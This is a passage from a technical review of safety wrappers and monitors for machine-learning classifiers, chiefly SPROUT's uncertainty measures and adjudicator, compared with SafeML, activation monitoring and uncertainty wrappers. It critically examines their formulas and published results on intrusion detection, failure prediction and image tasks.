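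UM9 uses an autoencoder, a neural network trained to reproduce its input after squeezing it through a narrow middle layer. For 40 features, SPROUT's default layers have 40, 20, 10, 20 and 40 neurons. The network can't copy 40 numbers through 10 neurons, so it has to learn regularities in the training data, and it usually reproduces familiar inputs better than strange ones. UM9 is the distance between the input $x$ and its reconstruction $\hat{x}$:

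$$\mathrm{UM9} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j (x_j - \hat{x}_j)^2}$$

If the reconstruction of the example record is off by 0.3 in one feature and 0.4 in another, and exact in the rest, UM9 is 0.5.

UM2 and UM3 use only the class probabilities $p_i$:

$$\mathrm{UM2} = 1 - \max_i p_i, \qquad \mathrm{UM3} = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

The record's UM2 is 0.30. The 2023 paper defined UM2 as the highest probability itself but still described a high value as a sign of uncertainty, so a completely sure classifier would have seemed completely unsure. The 2026 definition corrects this.

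UM3 is the entropy of the probabilities, which is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. Khokhar and colleagues give its maximum as 1, but the printed formula can reach 1.10 with three classes and natural logarithms. Dividing by the logarithm of the number of classes makes the maximum 1, and the *Entropy Uncertainty Scorer* in KNIME, a data-analysis program, does this. The record's entropy is 0.746 before the division, and dividing by $\ln 3$ gives a UM3 of $0.746/1.099 = 0.68$.

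Unlike UM2, UM3 (entropy) depends on how probability is distributed among the classes other than the most likely one. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 give the same UM2 as 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, but a lower UM3. With only two classes, the larger probability determines the smaller, so UM3 adds nothing to UM2.

### Measures that use other models

UM4 is the entropy of the probabilities from a naive Bayes model trained on the same data:

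$$\mathrm{UM4} = \mathrm{UM3}(\text{naive Bayes probabilities for } x)$$

Suppose naive Bayes, the second model, gives "scan" a probability of 0.85, "normal" 0.10 and "flood" 0.05. UM4 is then 0.47. This value reflects how uncertain the second model's prediction is, but not that its most probable class differs from the first model's.

UM5 adds the comparison. It uses a checker, a second classifier whose probabilities for the same input are $q$, and the printed formula is

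$$\mathrm{UM5} = (-1)^k\ \mathrm{UM3}(q)$$

where $k$ is 0 if the two classifiers predict the same class and 1 if they don't. According to the accompanying text, a value of 1 means high confidence that the prediction is correct, −1 means high confidence that it is wrong, and 0 means maximum uncertainty.

The formula contradicts the text. Entropy is high when a checker's output is uncertain, so the formula gives the largest values to the checkers with the least informative outputs. Replacing $\mathrm{UM3}(q)$ with $1 - \mathrm{UM3}(q)$ gives the behaviour that the text describes.

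| Checker | UM5 as printed | UM5 with 1 − UM3 |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees and is certain | 0 | 1 |
| Agrees but is almost completely unsure | close to 1 | close to 0 |
| Disagrees but is almost completely unsure | close to −1 | close to 0 |
| Disagrees and is certain | 0 | −1 |

In the printed version, a checker produces zero both when it is certain the classifier is right and when it is certain the classifier is wrong. This is more serious than a reversed scale, which a trained adjudicator could handle.

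UM6 is the average of UM5 over a set $C$ of several checkers, and UM7 applies the same average to a set $B$ of copies of one type of classifier, each trained on a different random sample of the training data:

$$\mathrm{UM6} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} \mathrm{UM5}(c), \qquad \mathrm{UM7} = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B} \mathrm{UM5}(b)$$

SPROUT's published software probably doesn't use the printed formula for UM7, unless its decision trees stop growing early enough to leave some uncertainty. UM7's copies are decision trees when it is applied to supervised classifiers (those trained on labeled examples) on tabular data. Fully grown trees always give one class a probability of 1, so their entropy is zero, and the printed formula would make UM7 zero for every input. Yet UM7 is the most influential measure in SPROUT's adjudicator for these classifiers. The values below use the corrected version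 of the formula.

For tabular data, the checker in UM5 is XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. Suppose XGBoost gives "scan" a probability of 0.90, "normal" 0.08 and "flood" 0.02. The entropy of these probabilities is 0.34 and XGBoost disagrees with the classifier, so UM5 is −0.66.

One of SPROUT's groups for UM6 consists of naive Bayes and two other simple statistical models. In the example, they contribute as follows:

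| Checker | Scan | Normal | Flood | Entropy | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.47 | −0.53 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.75 | +0.25 |
| Logistic regression | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.56 | −0.44 |

The average is −0.24. The printed formula would give −0.09 because it would give the most weight to the one checker that agrees, which is also the least confident. If three of ten fully grown trees predict "normal" and seven predict "scan", UM7 is $(3 - 7)/10 = -0.4$.

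A checker provides independent evidence only if it differs from the wrapped classifier. When Khokhar and colleagues wrap an image network, they leave that network out of the group used for UM6. They describe no such exception for UM5, which always uses the network VGG11 as its checker for images and XGBoost for tabular data. If the wrapped classifier is also VGG11, UM5 compares it with another VGG11 trained on the same photographs, and their agreement is very little evidence that the classification is correct.

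If a checker such as XGBoost is better than the wrapped classifier, the developers could use it instead, though a buyer who has to use a supplier's component may not have that option. The buyer can also combine several classifiers by voting, but SPROUT itself only blocks outputs.

### Labels of nearby inputs

A correct prediction should usually survive a small change to the input. *Fail-Controlled Classifiers* notes that this is easier to test with images than with tables. Shifting a photograph slightly leaves the sign the same, but changing one number in a traffic record may turn it into a record of something else. UM8 avoids inventing such records by using real ones. It finds the $k$ training examples closest to the input, runs the classifier on each of them, and computes the share that get the same label as the input:

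$$\mathrm{UM8} = \frac{\text{number of neighbours that the classifier labels like } x}{k}$$

SPROUT uses 19 neighbours. If the classifier labels 11 of them "normal" and the other 8 "scan", UM8 is 0.58 and the record is probably near a decision boundary.

UM8 compares the classifier's prediction only with its predictions for the neighbours, not with their true labels. If the classifier wrongly labels a whole region "normal", all 19 neighbours' predictions will match and UM8 will be 1. The training data already contains the true labels, so comparing the prediction with them as well would expose such a mistake.

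UM8's neighbours come from the training set, so the wrapper has to store that set and search it for each new input. Although the 2026 paper lists UM8 among the measures that need no training data for their set-up, the wrapper can't use it if the supplier won't share that data. In that case, only UM2 and UM3 remain.

Several of these measures are poorly suited to images. UM1 checks each pixel separately, but a pixel's brightness means little without the pixels around it. Naive Bayes has the same weakness. Khokhar and colleagues consider searching for neighbours among images impractical for most tasks. Their image version of SPROUT uses only UM2, UM3, UM5, UM6 and UM9.

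### The adjudicator

SPROUT now has a row of numbers for the record. In the version for supervised classifiers on tabular data, the row has 11 numbers because SPROUT computes UM6 for three groups of checkers, only one of which is in the table.

| Measure | Value | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| UM1, features outside the usual range | 0.40 | Ordinary |
| UM2, one minus the top probability | 0.30 | Some doubt |
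| UM3, entropy of the probabilities | 0.68 | Considerable doubt |
| UM4, entropy of naive Bayes | 0.47 | The second model is fairly sure of something |
| UM5, agreement with XGBoost | −0.66 | Strong disagreement |
| UM6, agreement with three simple models | −0.24 | Mild disagreement |
| UM7, agreement with ten decision trees | −0.40 | Disagreement |
| UM8, neighbours with the same label | 0.58 | Near a boundary |
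| UM9, reconstruction error | 0.50 | Depends on what is usual for this dataset |

A designer could combine these with a hand-written rule, such as "reject if UM5 and UM7 are both negative". SPROUT allows this, but Khokhar and colleagues instead train a classifier, called the adjudicator, to combine them. The adjudicator is a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees. One tree might first test whether UM7 is below zero, then whether UM5 is below −0.5, and classify the row as "wrong" if both are true. If 24 of the 30 trees classify the row as "wrong", SPROUT rejects the prediction and the network's defences receive a rejection instead of the label "normal".

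Training the adjudicator requires many predictions already known to be right or wrong. Khokhar and colleagues obtained them in this way:

1. They chose 26 of their 31 tabular datasets, which cover network attacks, forged biometric readings, failing hard disks and industrial sensors, and kept the other five for testing.
2. They split each of the 26 into a training part (70%) and a validation part (30%).
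3. They trained nine types of classifier on each training part, which gave 234 combinations of classifier and dataset.
4. They ran each classifier on the validation part and computed the uncertainty measures for every prediction.
5. They marked each prediction as correct or wrong and merged the results into a table of more than 13 million rows.
6. They trained several candidate adjudicators to predict the mark from the measures, and chose a random forest of 30 trees because it detected errors best.

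They repeated this with five different choices of datasets. Separate adjudicators handle images and classifiers trained without labels.

The adjudicator's inputs are measures such as "XGBoost disagrees", not the packets or heartbeats themselves. A rule learned from failing hard disks can therefore apply to network traffic. Khokhar and colleagues suggest that a single adjudicator could serve every task that uses the same measures. A developer with a new dataset can load the finished adjudicator without collecting examples of the classifier's errors. The checkers and the autoencoder still need training on the new data, which requires labels in the supervised version.

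For some of the measures, the same value can mean different things on different datasets. With two classes, UM2 can't exceed 0.5, so a value of 0.45 means the classifier is nearly guessing. With ten classes, the same value means the top class still has a probability of 0.55, which may be far ahead of the rest. UM9 has no upper limit and grows with the number of features and their scale, so an error of 0.5 could be small on one dataset and large on another. The adjudicator has no information about which dataset a row comes from. UM5, UM6 and UM7 have the same range on every dataset, which may be one reason they proved more useful.

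Khokhar and colleagues calculated how much each measure contributes to the adjudicators' decisions. For supervised tabular classifiers, UM5, UM6 and UM7 together account for 87%, UM2 and UM3 for 6%, and UM8 for less than half a percent. For images, agreement with the other networks (UM6) accounts for 48%, and the classifier's own probabilities (UM2 and UM3) for 33%. When two measures carry the same information, a random forest divides the credit between them, so a measure with a low share may still be useful by itself. The tabular figures are identical to those from 2023, even though the definition of UM2 and the choice of datasets have changed, so they probably describe the older adjudicator.

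The most useful measures are among those that need a lot of computation, because the wrapper has to run several other models for each input. SPROUT takes several times as long as the classifier alone. UM2 and UM3 add almost no computation.

The training procedure also ignores how bad errors and rejections are, which Chow writes as $C_e$ and $C_r$. But a random forest gives each record a score between 0 and 1, so a developer who fears missed attacks more than unnecessary checks could reject a record when as few as five of the 30 trees classify it as wrong.

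### What other designs need to see

SPROUT assesses one prediction at a time without looking inside the model. SafeML, which Aslansefat and colleagues proposed in 2020, compares whole batches of inputs with the training data. *Increasing the Confidence of Deep Neural Networks by Coverage Analysis* (Rossolini and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to monitor the neurons inside a network. The uncertainty wrappers of Michael Kläs and his colleagues use information about the circumstances of a prediction to estimate an upper limit for the probability of error.

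| Design | What it uses at run time | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| SPROUT | One input, the class probabilities and the answers of other models | Accept or reject |
| SafeML | A batch of recent inputs and their predicted labels | A distance from the training data |
| Activation monitoring | One input and the activity of the network's neurons | A confidence score for the prediction |
| Uncertainty wrapper | The prediction and data about the circumstances, such as rain or darkness | An upper limit for the error probability |

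#### Distances over batches

SafeML compares distributions. For each feature, it uses the empirical cumulative distribution function $F(v)$, which is the share of recorded values that are at most $v$. One way to measure the distance between a training set and a recent batch is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between their two functions:

$$D = \max_v\ \lvert F_{\text{training}}(v) - F_{\text{batch}}(v) \rvert$$

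Suppose 20% of the training images labeled "80" had an average brightness below 50. This evening, 80% of the images that the sign reader labels "80" are that dark. At a brightness of 50, the gap between the two fractions is 0.6, so $D$ is at least 0.6. Either the road is much darker than in the training data, or the sign reader is giving the label "80" to the wrong images. SafeML can detect this gap without the true labels or any information about the classifier's internals.

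A batch has to be large enough to rule out chance. If ten independent images come from the same distribution as a very large training set, $D$ will exceed about 0.41 one time in twenty. With a hundred images, that value falls to about 0.13. At 30 frames a second, a camera needs more than three seconds to record a hundred frames, and these provide far less information than a hundred independent images because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. A monitor that tests many features also needs stricter limits, because a few features will exceed the one-in-twenty limit by chance.

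A distance over a batch doesn't show which of the hundred labels are wrong, and most of those labels will already have reached the car's speed controller. SafeML is therefore a monitor in the looser sense. It is better suited to detecting a change in conditions than to blocking a single misread sign. When it detects a change, the car can slow down or the driver can take over. Khokhar and colleagues say that monitors based on such distances require complex, multi-step processes.

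#### Activity inside the network

For each input, a neuron in a neural network computes one number, called its activation. Activation monitoring records these numbers while the network processes examples that the developers trust, and stores a summary of them for each class. When a new input arrives, the monitor compares the resulting activations with the summary for the predicted class.

In a simple version, the summary is a range. Suppose a neuron's activation stayed between 0 and 4 for all the trusted images of "80" signs. If the network labels a new image "80" but the neuron's activation is 9, it has reached the same label through different internal activity. One such neuron may mean nothing, so the monitor counts the out-of-range neurons and lowers its confidence score as the count rises.

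This resembles UM1 but uses neurons instead of features. It works better for photographs because neurons in the later layers respond to shapes and patterns, which are more closely related to the class than single pixels are. Khokhar and colleagues describe the design of Rossolini and colleagues as lightweight and aimed especially at adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an image to cause a misclassification. The activations caused by such images could be distinguished from ordinary ones.

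The monitor is a white-box design, since it needs access to the network's structure. Activation patterns also differ between networks, so developers have to record new summaries whenever they retrain the model.

#### A limit on the error probability

SPROUT's values and SafeML's distances have no direct meaning for an engineer who has to show that errors are rare enough. The uncertainty wrappers of Kläs and colleagues return a probability instead. They treat the classifier as a black box and use information about the circumstances of each prediction, such as the output of a rain sensor or the time of day.

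The developers run the classifier on labeled data for which conditions such as lighting and rain are known. A decision tree then divides the data into groups with different error rates, for example "bright and dry" and "dark and raining". For each group, a statistical formula gives an upper limit on the error probability at a chosen level of confidence. At run time, the wrapper finds the new image's group and returns that group's limit along with the label.

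If the classifier made no errors on a group of $n$ independent images, the upper limit $u$ on its error probability for that group, at 95% confidence, is the solution of $(1-u)^n = 0.05$. If the error probability were higher than $u$, the chance of getting all $n$ images right would be less than 5%.

| Group | Images | Errors | Limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright and dry | 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |
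| Dark and raining | 60 | 0 | 4.9% |

The classifier made no mistakes in either group, but the second group's limit is almost fifty times as high because there is so little evidence for it. SPROUT's measures don't adjust for scarce evidence in this way. Its adjudicator learns from 13 million predictions on other datasets, and its decision doesn't reflect how few of them resemble the present case.

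An uncertainty wrapper also estimates the probability that the car is in conditions the developers didn't build the classifier for, such as a country with different signs. If that probability is 1% and the engineer cautiously counts every such case as an error, the limit for a dark and rainy road rises from 4.9% to 5.8%.

The limit applies to a whole group. Unless the developers included a factor for obstructed signs, two images taken a second apart in the same rain get the same limit, even if a lorry hides half the sign in one of them. The limit is also valid only if the labeled data resemble the roads where the car will drive. A wrapper could combine the two approaches by using some of SPROUT's measures as additional factors for dividing the data into groups.

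The limit is a probability, so the wrapper can use it directly in Chow's rule. If an error is 50 times as bad as a rejection, the wrapper should reject any label whose error probability is above 2%. It will deliver the labels from bright, dry roads and reject every label from dark, rainy ones, even though the classifier made no mistakes on the dark, rainy ones. To bring the limit below 2%, the developers would need at least 149 images from such roads, all labeled correctly by the classifier.

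## How well do wrappers work in error detection, intrusion detection and failure prediction?

In published tests, safety wrappers rejected anything from none to all of a classifier's errors. The best results are the hardest to interpret because the wrappers were probably better classifiers than the ones they checked, or may have been trained on attacks and failures that those classifiers were not trained on.

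### Detectors that check detectors

Most of these tests involve one of three tasks. In error detection, a classifier uses measurements from a running system, such as memory use and response times, to determine whether the system is in an erroneous state. In intrusion detection, it identifies attacks on a computer or network. In failure prediction, it predicts whether a piece of equipment will fail. For example, Khokhar and colleagues use readings from hard disks' built-in sensors, where a reading counts as "failure" if the disk has failed or will fail later.

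In each task, the classifier monitors another system, and the wrapper monitors the classifier. Suppose an intruder is copying files from a company's server and the classifier labels the traffic "normal". The wrapper can withhold that label if it detects signs that the label may be wrong, but it cannot detect the intruder directly.

| Task | A dangerous misclassification | What a rejection could lead to |
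|---|---|---|
| Error detection | A corrupted program labeled "normal" | The system runs a self-test |
| Intrusion detection | An attack labeled "normal" | An analyst examines the traffic |
| Failure prediction | A failing disk labeled "healthy" | A technician tests the disk or copies its data |

The usual scores for wrappers don't distinguish between rejecting a correct "normal" prediction, which wastes a few minutes of an analyst's time, and rejecting a correct "attack" prediction, which withholds a valid alarm. Withholding the alarm does little harm if analysts check rejections as promptly as alarms, but it could be serious if they leave rejections until last.

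### SPROUT on new datasets

Zoppi and colleagues first tested SPROUT, the wrapper that combines up to nine uncertainty measures, in 2023. They used 33 public datasets: 11 of network attacks, 10 of forged biometric readings, seven of hardware monitoring, three from connected devices and industrial equipment, and two of small images. They ran eight classifiers, from logistic regression to neural networks, on each dataset. They trained SPROUT's adjudicator on 29 of the datasets and tested it on the other four: SDN20 and UNSW-NB15 (network attacks), Fingerprint (genuine and forged fingerprints) and MNIST (handwritten digits).

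In 2026, Khokhar and colleagues extended the tests to three kinds of classifier, each with its own adjudicators.

| Kind of classifier | Classifiers | Datasets | Datasets held out per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, on tables | 9 | 31 | 5 |
| Unsupervised, on tables | 8 | 9 | 2 |
| Neural networks, on images | 6 | 4 | 1 |

Holding out whole datasets is a demanding test for the adjudicator because it has to apply what it learned from, for example, hard disks to network traffic. The 13 million predictions in its training data come from only 26 datasets, so they are less varied than their number suggests. The image adjudicators each learned from three datasets.

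SPROUT's checkers, however, train on labeled records from the new dataset, as the classifier does. Neither study describes excluding any type of attack from training, so the results apply to types of attack that the classifier and its checkers were trained on.

In both studies, the wrong predictions that SPROUT let through made up less than 10% of all predictions for every supervised classifier on tabular data, including some that had error rates near 40% on their own. The most striking case is logistic regression on SDN20. The classifier was wrong on 22.63% of records, and SPROUT removed every error by rejecting 22.64% of predictions, which means it rejected only one correct prediction per 10,000 records.

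A wrapper needs very good information about the right answers to reject so precisely. The most likely explanation is that XGBoost and the other tree-based checkers classify SDN20 almost perfectly, so whenever they disagree with logistic regression, logistic regression is wrong. If so, replacing logistic regression with XGBoost would also provide correct labels for nearly all of the 2,263 rejected records.

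The studies compare each wrapped classifier only with the same classifier unwrapped. They don't compare SPROUT with its best checker used alone, or with a simpler wrapper that rejects a prediction whenever XGBoost disagrees. It is therefore unclear how much SPROUT's other measures and trained adjudicator add.

SPROUT was much less precise on UNSW-NB15, where it halved the errors of a decision tree but four in ten of its rejections were needless. For TabNet, a neural network for tabular data, the share of rejections on UNSW-NB15 was about equal to the original error rate, as it was for logistic regression on SDN20. But many errors remained. The definitions of the measures imply how many correct predictions SPROUT must have rejected. Since $\phi = \phi_m + \phi_c$ and $\varepsilon = \phi_m + \varepsilon_w$,

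$$\phi = \varepsilon \quad\Rightarrow\quad \phi_c = \varepsilon_w$$

So SPROUT withheld one correct label for every error it let through. A wrapper's rejection rate can match the error rate even if the wrapper rejects correct predictions and lets errors through.

### Problems with the reported figures

For supervised classifiers on tabular data, Khokhar and colleagues plotted average results over five adjudicators with different test sets, but they list the members of only one set. Unless SDN20 was in all five test sets, some of the adjudicators probably trained on it, and its average would mix results on new and familiar data.

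The SDN20 figures for logistic regression also match those from 2023 to four decimal places. They probably come from the earlier study, because five newly trained adjudicators are unlikely to reproduce its result so exactly.

Anyone repeating the work would also get wrong residual errors by copying the 2026 paper's sample code for computing the scores. The code expresses the rejection rate as a percentage but subtracts it from 1 to get the residual error. If SPROUT rejects 20% of predictions, the code computes a residual error below −19. The mistake is probably only in the example, because the scores in the text are consistent with each other.

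### Unsupervised detectors

Unsupervised detectors learn without labels, so they are useful when nobody has examples of attacks or failures. They typically treat most of the data as normal and look for records that stand out. Khokhar and colleagues plotted results for eight such detectors on two datasets, Mechanical Failure (machinery in power plants) and HAI Pressure (a power plant's control system). SPROUT at least halved the errors of every detector, but on HAI Pressure it still missed a substantial share of them.

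One of the researchers' two reasons is that SPROUT's checkers for these detectors also learn without labels, which makes them worse at recognising mistakes. This is plausible, because agreement with other unsupervised detectors accounts for about 64% of the adjudicator's decisions, compared with 15% for the detector's own probabilities and 12% for the autoencoder's reconstruction error.

Their other reason is that unsupervised classifiers always make more errors than supervised ones. The plotted error rates don't show this. They stay below 7% for the unsupervised detectors and reach nearly 40% for the supervised classifiers, although on different datasets. A low error rate can also be uninformative when anomalies are rare. If 3% of records come from failing machines, a program that labels everything "normal" has an error rate of 3% but detects no failures. Coverage has the same weakness because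 it combines missed failures with false alarms, so a wrapper could halve a detector's errors by rejecting only false alarms and still catch none of the missed failures.

### Images

SPROUT's results on images varied widely. On a ten-class version of Food-101, a set of food photographs, it reduced the error probability of the neural network AlexNet from 0.1669 to 0.0328, a coverage of about 80%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, it rejected almost all errors while rejecting few inputs overall. On Flower and FER2013, it reduced error rates only slightly.

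Khokhar and colleagues don't explain the difference. FER2013 contains faces labeled by expression, and several networks may well misread an ambiguous face in the same way. That would weaken SPROUT's image version, which relies on agreement between networks for well over half of its decision. The adjudicator also learned from only three datasets, so its rules may not carry over to a different kind of picture. Someone who tried SPROUT on food photographs would have badly misjudged how it performs on faces.

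### Failure prediction has the least evidence

Seven of the 31 tabular datasets concern hardware failures, but the plotted results for supervised classifiers cover only SDN20, UNSW-NB15 and Fingerprint. The hard-disk data appear in training and in at least one test set, but no score is reported for them. The only plotted result for failure prediction is the unsupervised one on the Mechanical Failure dataset.

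A score for the hard disks would not have been a clean test anyway, because the adjudicator had probably been trained on predictions about the same disks. One test set contains BackBlaze 2020, a year of records from the storage company Backblaze. The adjudicator's training data still included BackBlaze 17-20, which has 132,155 records. The four yearly datasets for 2017 to 2020 have 132,161 in total, so BackBlaze 17-20 is almost certainly those four years combined. The adjudicator's inputs are uncertainty measures rather than disk readings, which makes the overlap less harmful but doesn't remove it.

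The labels also combine disks that have already failed with disks that will fail later, so a detector could score well by recognising dead disks, which is easy and of little use. An operator would want to know how many days before a failure the detector gives a warning, and whether the wrapper rejects a wrong "healthy" prediction while there is still time to copy the data, but none of these studies reports either.

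### Running time

SPROUT made classification take about four times as long for supervised classifiers on tabular data, and about five times as long for unsupervised detectors and neural networks for images. If an unsupervised detector can just keep up with a network's traffic, adding SPROUT would let it examine only about one record in five on the same computer.

These factors must be averages. For every record in a table, SPROUT runs about nine other classifiers, a group of decision trees, an autoencoder and a search for similar training records. This computation is nearly the same whichever classifier SPROUT wraps, so a fast classifier like logistic regression will probably slow down by much more than a factor of four, and a large neural network by less.

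The researchers rate the search for similar records among the slowest measures, yet it hardly affects the supervised adjudicator's decisions. In 2023, Zoppi and colleagues planned to investigate whether they could drop such measures, but the 2026 version still includes the search. Khokhar and colleagues suggest that users with limited computing power build a version from the measures that need little computation. They expect this version to catch fewer errors but don't report how many fewer.

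### Attacks and failures that the classifier had never encountered

A deployed detector will eventually meet an attack that didn't exist during its training. In the 2025 version of *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues simulated this by removing some classes of anomaly from the training data but leaving them in the test data. They used three datasets, and each classifier only had to distinguish normal records from anomalies.

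| Dataset | Task | Withheld from training | Withheld classes as a share of the test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CICIDS18 | Intrusion detection | Two kinds of password guessing, and infiltration | 20% |
| ARANCINO | Error detection | Errors in three software services | 8% |
| MetroPT | Equipment failures | Oil leaks | 12% |

MetroPT tests failure detection more than prediction, since its anomalies are leaks that are already affecting the equipment.

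The best-known result is for a decision tree with an input check, a second program that can reject a record before the tree classifies it. The check used Extra Trees, an algorithm that combines many partly random decision trees.

| Dataset | Tree's errors without the check | Errors with the check | Rejected | Coverage | Rejection precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CICIDS18 | 12.3% | 2.6% | 22.2% | 79% | 44% |
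| ARANCINO | 6.3% | 2.1% | 6.6% | 66% | 64% |
| MetroPT | 12.6% | 0.0% | 12.6% | 99.7% | 99.5% |

All three are much better than random rejection. On CICIDS18, for example, the check caught 79% of the errors by rejecting 22.2% of records, while rejecting the same share at random would catch about 22%. The MetroPT result is close to ideal. The tree labeled nearly every oil leak "normal" and made almost no other mistakes, and the check rejected the oil leaks and little else.

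Attacks of an unknown kind make up a fifth of the CICIDS18 test set but far less of the traffic on a real network, where the figures would be very different. When the researchers tested the check on the withheld attacks alone, it rejected 83% of them, which is 16.6% of the whole test set. The other rejected records, 5.6% of the set, must be of familiar kinds, so the check rejects about 7% of familiar records. Suppose a network produces a million records a day and 1,000 of them belong to a new attack. At the same rates, the check would reject about 830 of these and 70,000 others. An analyst would have to examine around 85 rejected records to find one from the new attack.

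### Why a probability threshold failed

Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues also tried rejecting every prediction with a probability below 0.8. This rejected none of the decision tree's predictions, because the tree gave each one a probability of 1.

A decision tree computes a class's probability from the training records in the leaf that the input reaches. If 30 of 40 were normal, "normal" gets 0.75. But in a fully grown tree, each leaf contains only one class. If a new kind of attack reaches a leaf with 40 normal records, the tree returns "normal" with a probability of 1. Changing the probability threshold can't help, since right and wrong answers all have a probability of 1. The developers would have to limit the tree's growth, for example by requiring at least 50 training records in each leaf.

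The random forest, which averages many trees, gave varying probabilities but was still far too confident. The threshold rejected almost none of the withheld attacks and oil leaks, and 4% of the withheld software errors. For logistic regression on CICIDS18, the same threshold rejected 62% of all predictions. These included 93% of the errors, but only 37% of the rejected predictions were wrong.

A threshold chosen separately for each classifier can do much better. In the 2024 version of the study, Zoppi and colleagues set it so that about 15% of a classifier's predictions on separate validation data would fall below it. For the random forest, the results on the test data were:

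| Dataset | Errors before | Errors after | Rejected | Rejection precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CICIDS18 | 12.3% | 3.9% | 9.7% | 87% |
| ARANCINO | 6.3% | 4.6% | 10.1% | 17% |
| MetroPT | 12.6% | 11.4% | 3.8% | 30% |

On CICIDS18, this took almost no computing time and caught 68% of the errors. An input check on the same forest caught 81% but rejected more than twice as many records. So the forest's probabilities contained useful information about attacks, which the fixed threshold of 0.8 missed. On MetroPT they contained very little, because the forest's confidence was as high for oil leaks as for normal operation.

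### What had the input check learned from?

The input check rejects the same records whichever classifier it guards, and its rejections closely match the withheld classes.

| | CICIDS18 | ARANCINO | MetroPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld classes, as a share of the test data | 20% | 8% | 12% |
| Share of all records rejected | 22.2% | 6.6% | 12.6% |
| Share of withheld records rejected | 83% | 82% | 100% |
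| Share of other records rejected (calculated) | about 7% | about 0% | under 1% |

On ARANCINO and MetroPT, the check rejected most or all of the records from the withheld classes and hardly any others. A program that had learned only what familiar data look like would probably also reject some unusual but familiar records.

In the 2024 version, Zoppi and colleagues describe the input check as a binary classifier that decides whether a record belongs to the training distribution or is unknown. The two algorithms they used, Extra Trees and linear discriminant analysis, are supervised and need labeled examples of both classes. Some of the training data must therefore have been labeled "unknown", but they don't say in either version of the study what those data were.

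The check's examples of the unknown could have come from three obvious sources. The first is artificial records, but the researchers explain that they avoided these for tabular data because a record with random changes may still be an ordinary one. The second is the familiar anomalies. The check would then have rejected many familiar attacks and errors too, which doesn't fit the very low rejection rates on ARANCINO and MetroPT unless such records were rare in the test data. The third is the withheld classes themselves. This fits the figures best, though only the researchers' code could confirm it.

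If so, the check was built using examples of oil leaks that were missing from the decision tree's training data. The results would show that a second program can fill a known gap in the first one's training, which is useful when an operator has examples of a new attack but can't retrain a supplier's classifier. They would reveal very little about how well the check detects attacks for which nobody has examples yet.

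### Would a second detector have done as well?

Every withheld record in these datasets is an anomaly, so an operator could treat each rejection as an alarm. The tree and the check would then act together as one detector that classifies every record. The published figures set an upper limit on that detector's errors.

The check doesn't change the labels it accepts, so any errors among them remain. The withheld anomalies it rejects are now labelled correctly. The only new errors are normal records that the check rejects, and these can't outnumber the rejected records from outside the withheld classes.

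| | CICIDS18 | ARANCINO | MetroPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors of the tree alone | 12.3% | 6.3% | 12.6% |
| Errors that the check lets through | 2.6% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Rejected records outside the withheld classes | 5.6% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Maximum errors if every rejection is an alarm | 8.2% | 2.1% | 0.6% |

The last two rows could be off by about half a percentage point because the shares of withheld records are rounded. Even so, this combined detector makes fewer errors than the tree on all three datasets and never withholds an answer. On ARANCINO and MetroPT, rejecting the records has almost no advantage over raising an alarm.

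Treating rejections as alarms also avoids withholding correct warnings. On CICIDS18, attacks that the check rejected made up 16.6% of the test set, but rejected records that the tree had mislabeled made up only 9.8%. The check therefore withheld correct attack labels for at least 6.8% of all records.

Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues found something similar in their own experiment with stacking, in which a random forest makes the final decision from the outputs of several wrapped classifiers. The random forest learned that a rejection usually means an anomaly, and it reached almost perfect accuracy on MetroPT. The researchers list its failure to reject any withheld records as a possible danger. On MetroPT, however, rejecting the oil leaks was unnecessary because the random forest labeled them correctly.

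The check can't replace the tree, because it was trained to separate familiar records from unfamiliar ones, and familiar attacks belong with the familiar records. The study doesn't include a fair comparison, which would test the pair against a single Extra Trees classifier trained to detect anomalies on their combined training examples. If that classifier did as well as the pair, the benefit would come from better training data and not from the wrapper.

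### Combining several wrapped classifiers

The 2025 study also combined wrapped classifiers to try to reduce needless rejections. In a recovery block, when one classifier rejects a record, the record goes to the next. When the last classifier was the decision tree, whose threshold was ineffective, the block never rejected a record, even if it was a withheld attack, error or leak. Without the tree at the end, the block rejected 73% of the withheld attacks in CICIDS18 and 48% of the withheld errors in ARANCINO.

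Voting left the fewest errors overall, on both tables and images, but delivered fewer correct answers than the random forest on its own. Voting works best when classifiers make different mistakes, and these often made the same ones. Averaged over the three tabular datasets, the decision tree and logistic regression, each with a threshold of 0.8, delivered wrong labels for 10.4% and 8.4% of records respectively. Both were wrong on about 6% of records, compared with the roughly 0.9% expected if their errors were independent.

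The researchers altered photographs to produce unknown inputs for the image tests. The simple threshold was more useful on images than on tabular data. The threshold and an input check together rejected almost 90% of the VGG11 network's errors on FER2013, but they also withheld many correct labels. FER2013 is one of the datasets on which SPROUT achieved little, but the two results aren't directly comparable because the test images differed.

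Some of the figures for images contradict each other. One input check for the DenseNet network reportedly rejected between 83% and 99% of the altered images, which made up 20% of the test data. It should therefore have rejected at least 16% of all images, but the reported average is 3.2%. Either one of the numbers is wrong or they come from different test sets.

### Replication

The four papers on SPROUT and fail-controlled classifiers come from overlapping teams centred on the University of Florence, and no other group appears to have published a replication. The 2024 and 2025 comparisons agree closely, but they use the same three tabular datasets and withhold the same classes, so any flaw in the setup would affect both. The datasets and code are public, so another group could repeat the comparison with the withheld classes also hidden from the input check, and report how well the check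 works as a detector on its own.

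## What happens after an output has been blocked?

When a monitor blocks a label from a car's sign reader, the car still has to drive at some speed. It can run another classifier on the image or fall back on something simpler that doesn't need the label, such as the speed limit stored in its map or a controller that brakes. Another classifier may supply the missing label, but it takes time and may also be wrong. A simpler fallback is easier to trust but usually does the job less well.

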